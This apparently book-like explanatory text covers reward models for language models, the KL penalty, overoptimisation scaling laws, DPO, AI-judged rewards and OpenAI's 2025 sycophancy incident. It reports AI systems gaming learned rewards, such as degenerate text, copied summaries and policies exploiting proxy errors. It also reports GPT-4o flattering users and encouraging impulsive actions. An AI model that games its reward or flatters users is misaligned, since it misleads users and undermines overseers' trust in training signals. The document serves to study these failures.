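To make a reward model, the teams take a language model and replace its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The Atari reward model had to learn from its labels what a ball looks like, but a reward model built from a language model already represents a good deal about words and sentences, so it mainly has to learn from the labels what raters prefer.

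For simple tasks, a few thousand labels were enough. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in either a positive or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Using 20,000 labels brought no clear improvement.

These large networks overfit quickly, so Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass through their labels. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, even one pass caused overfitting, because the same answer appears in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once.

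### Labels in batches

Ziegler and colleagues compared online labelling with collecting every label from the original model's output. The choice made no difference for style. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with online labels 64% of the time, according to the paper's results table (71% in its introduction). The comparison used few training runs, and the team warns that runs vary considerably.

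Online labelling was nevertheless hard to manage. A bug in data collection, reward learning or policy training could break the whole run. Raters had to answer quickly, and the reward model might already have trained on a careless rater's answers by the time quality checks identified that person. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting a batch of labels, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and repeating the cycle.

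Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models trained only to imitate demonstrations, and some from policies trained on a reward model. In each round, the policy therefore trains on a frozen reward model, as the Atari agents did when they found loopholes.

### The penalty for drifting

To limit this, all three teams subtract a penalty when the policy π makes an answer more likely than the starting model ρ did. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the reward is

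$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where *r* is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training therefore maximises

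$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho).$$

The policy that does this best multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose a post has three possible summaries: a dull one, a good one and a padded one. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, but the padded summary is really worth −1. With β = 1, the original probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 become weights of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, 1.69, gives the third row of the table.

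| Policy | Dull | Good | Padded | Average predicted reward | Average true value | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.07 | −0.28 | 2.21 |

As the penalty weakens, the predicted reward keeps rising, while the true value rises a little and then falls sharply. With no penalty, the policy would write the padded summary every time. The penalty keeps that summary rare only because the starting model seldom wrote it, so the penalty gives little protection against a fault the starting model already has.

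Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety, as an entropy bonus does. In the style tasks it was also part of the goal, because raters judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. When the team trained on an automatic measure of positive sentiment without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

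One bug showed how much the penalty contributes to fluent text. It reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty in a way that kept the output close to natural language. Raters had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep and found the problem only after training had finished.

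For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}[\log\pi(x)].$$

Without the extra term, training on human preferences lowered performance on several public tests, including question answering and translation from French. Adding the term greatly reduced these drops without making raters like the answers less.

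### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels for each task. The models learned mostly to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries whole from the source. They copied selectively, though, and skipped irrelevant opening remarks.

Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they preferred summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences to the trained model's 55% and 60% of the time, respectively.

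One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each task. The copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, while the original GPT-2's were accurate in 6 cases on each. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. These instructions explain why the model copied, but not why raters so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

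As with the robot hand's fake grasp, more labels from the same raters would not have fixed this. The researchers also disagreed with the raters, and sometimes with one another. When picking the best of four answers, they agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, and with the raters less than half the time. (Random picks would agree 25% of the time.)

Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with the raters, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring their agreement with the researchers. On a sample of pairs, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are not comparable with those from 2019, because each comparison now involved two summaries instead of four.

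The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those the posters wrote themselves 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries was preferred 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for this lowered their preference rates by about five points, but even then a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model was preferred about 65% of the time.

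Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of hours of labelling, far more than Atari required. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, whereas comparing a pair of Atari clips took a few seconds.

### From summaries to instructions

InstructGPT extended the method to almost any task that customers typed into OpenAI's test interface, including writing stories, answering questions and rewriting text. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The team first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and then trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts that needed no labels. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, though pairs from the same ranking are far from independent.

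Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT gave made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

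Reward learning accounts for only part of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3. InstructGPT also learned from demonstrations, and these alone were enough for raters to prefer its answers to GPT-3's. Training on the reward model improved the answers further, and the gain over demonstrations alone is the better measure of what comparisons added.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so accuracy could hardly be much higher. The raters were still a small, selected group, and the paper describes the result as alignment to the preferences of the raters and researchers, rather than to human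 values in general.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising a policy too far against the reward model. They trained several policies with different values of β and had people compare the summaries with the human-written ones. At first, people liked the summaries more as the predicted reward rose. With further optimisation, people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

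Collecting enough human judgements to study this effect in detail would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

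They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its distance from the starting policy has a formula,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 for *n* = 60,000.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The formulas that fitted the gold score best were

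$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β; this β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, *a* describes how fast quality improves at first, and *b* how strongly the proxy's errors eventually reduce it.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-*n*, it lies at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and the whole gain has vanished at twice that distance. With made-up coefficients *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the best gold score is 1 at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at

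$$d = e^{a/b - 1}.$$

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data and did not derive them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, which they say is probably wrong. But they settled on the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000, so its fit above 1,000 was a prediction.

Larger reward models gave better results. With 90,000 training labels, *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while *a* stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, though the coefficients changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same labels four times did not.

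Gao and colleagues also found, somewhat unexpectedly, that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy began with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They compared only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty used in the standard procedure allowed a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty's effect resembled that of stopping training earlier. They caution that this result could depend on the algorithm's settings.

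They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

$$b\,d\log k.$$

Four rounds would add 1.39*bd* compared with one. This is a calculation under those assumptions, which they did not test, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

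The experiment doesn't cover answers that fool raters, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct even where a person would see that they were wrong. People's judgments are also less consistent than the gold model's scores, and the gold model's errors may resemble those of the proxies.

Later work has extended the result more than it has overturned it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, with the language model GPT-4 judging the answers. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in *d* did about as well, so these results only weakly support the logarithm in the formula. Correcting for length changed how quality varied with KL but did not eliminate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.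 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but gave no explicit law for its effect.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training a language model by reinforcement learning involves several large networks and constant sampling of new text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to avoid both. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty,

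$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing *Z* would require a sum over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same *Z*, and it cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, it is

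$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\rho(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\rho(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function.

In the three-summary example with β = 1, the best policy raises the good summary's probability from 0.29 to 0.467, a change of 0.48 in its logarithm, and lowers the dull one's from 0.70 to 0.414, a change of −0.52. The difference between these changes is 1.00, which equals the difference between the summaries' rewards. The reward model can therefore be recovered from the changes in probability, apart from a constant for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

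Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank in the wrong order. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning with PPO. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarise, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. These results make DPO a serious alternative to PPO at that scale, but they depend partly on how well the PPO versions were tuned.

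DPO removes the separate reward model but still assumes that raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and it still merges the preferences of people who disagree. The problem of error-free labels also remains. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β.

The standard version also learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs. It never samples new answers during training, so nobody sees or corrects what the policy writes as it changes. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one training run and asked whether it was overoptimisation. The 2024 study found that such methods overoptimise.

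### Other sources of reward

A language model can also supply the preferences by comparing pairs of answers using a rubric, a human-written description of a good answer. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that used this approach to train models to be harmless, with the rubric as the only human supervision of the preference labels. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for a model to choose which of two responses better satisfies one named principle, ignoring every other quality. Questions about a single principle are less ambiguous than asking which answer is better overall, a judgment that Ziegler and colleagues found hard even for conscientious raters.

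Some evidence suggests that AI judgements can stand in for human ones. In the DPO study, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% to 70% of one set of summary pairs, while people agreed with each other on 65%. On an easier set, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% to 86% of pairs, and people agreed with each other on 87%. But GPT-4's judgements depended on the wording of the prompt. It preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time with a simple prompt and 54% with one that also asked about conciseness, compared with 58% for people. With the simple prompt, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Writing a rubric for an AI judge is therefore still a form of reward design, like writing the notes for the 2017 contractors.

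For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by checking the answer, such as by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution or running code on test cases. This reward needs no human raters or model of their preferences, so it is more like an Atari score than a learned reward. It can still be incomplete, because code can pass a weak test without working in general, and a correct number may come with a useless explanation.

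Researchers have combined programmed and learned rewards from the start. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation that lacked a full stop in the right place, whatever its style.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a failed update that year, describes a much broader mixture of reward signals for the models behind ChatGPT. Training begins with imitation of good responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then combines rewards for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The post doesn't specify which signals come from human comparisons, AI judgements or programs, or how much weight each has. It does show that a learned model of raters' preferences, which had supplied the whole reward in 2017, no longer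 did so by 2025.

People still wrote some of the example responses and the rules, and users rated answers and compared them side by side. Before a release, experienced staff talked to the new model at length to catch faults that the automatic tests had missed. Much of this work is harder to replace than comparing clips, because it involves deciding what the model should do.

### When users' approval became a reward

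On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

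Changing the weights of two reward signals can reverse what the model learns, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' feedback scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the feedback has a weight of 20%, the candid answer gets the higher combined score, 0.84 to 0.50. At 50%, the flattering answer does, 0.65 to 0.60.

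The feedback itself may have favoured the wrong behaviour, as with the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object. A button press records how someone feels about an answer before they have acted on the advice and seen how it turned out.

The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suggested they liked it. A test that relies on users' approval can't show that the model has learned to seek too much of it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

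The evidence for what caused the sycophancy is limited. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes, each of which seemed beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It also says that the model's memory of earlier conversations worsened the effect in some cases. OpenAI doesn't report training a version with every change except the thumbs data, which would show how much that signal contributed. It responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and allowing problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch even when user ratings look good.
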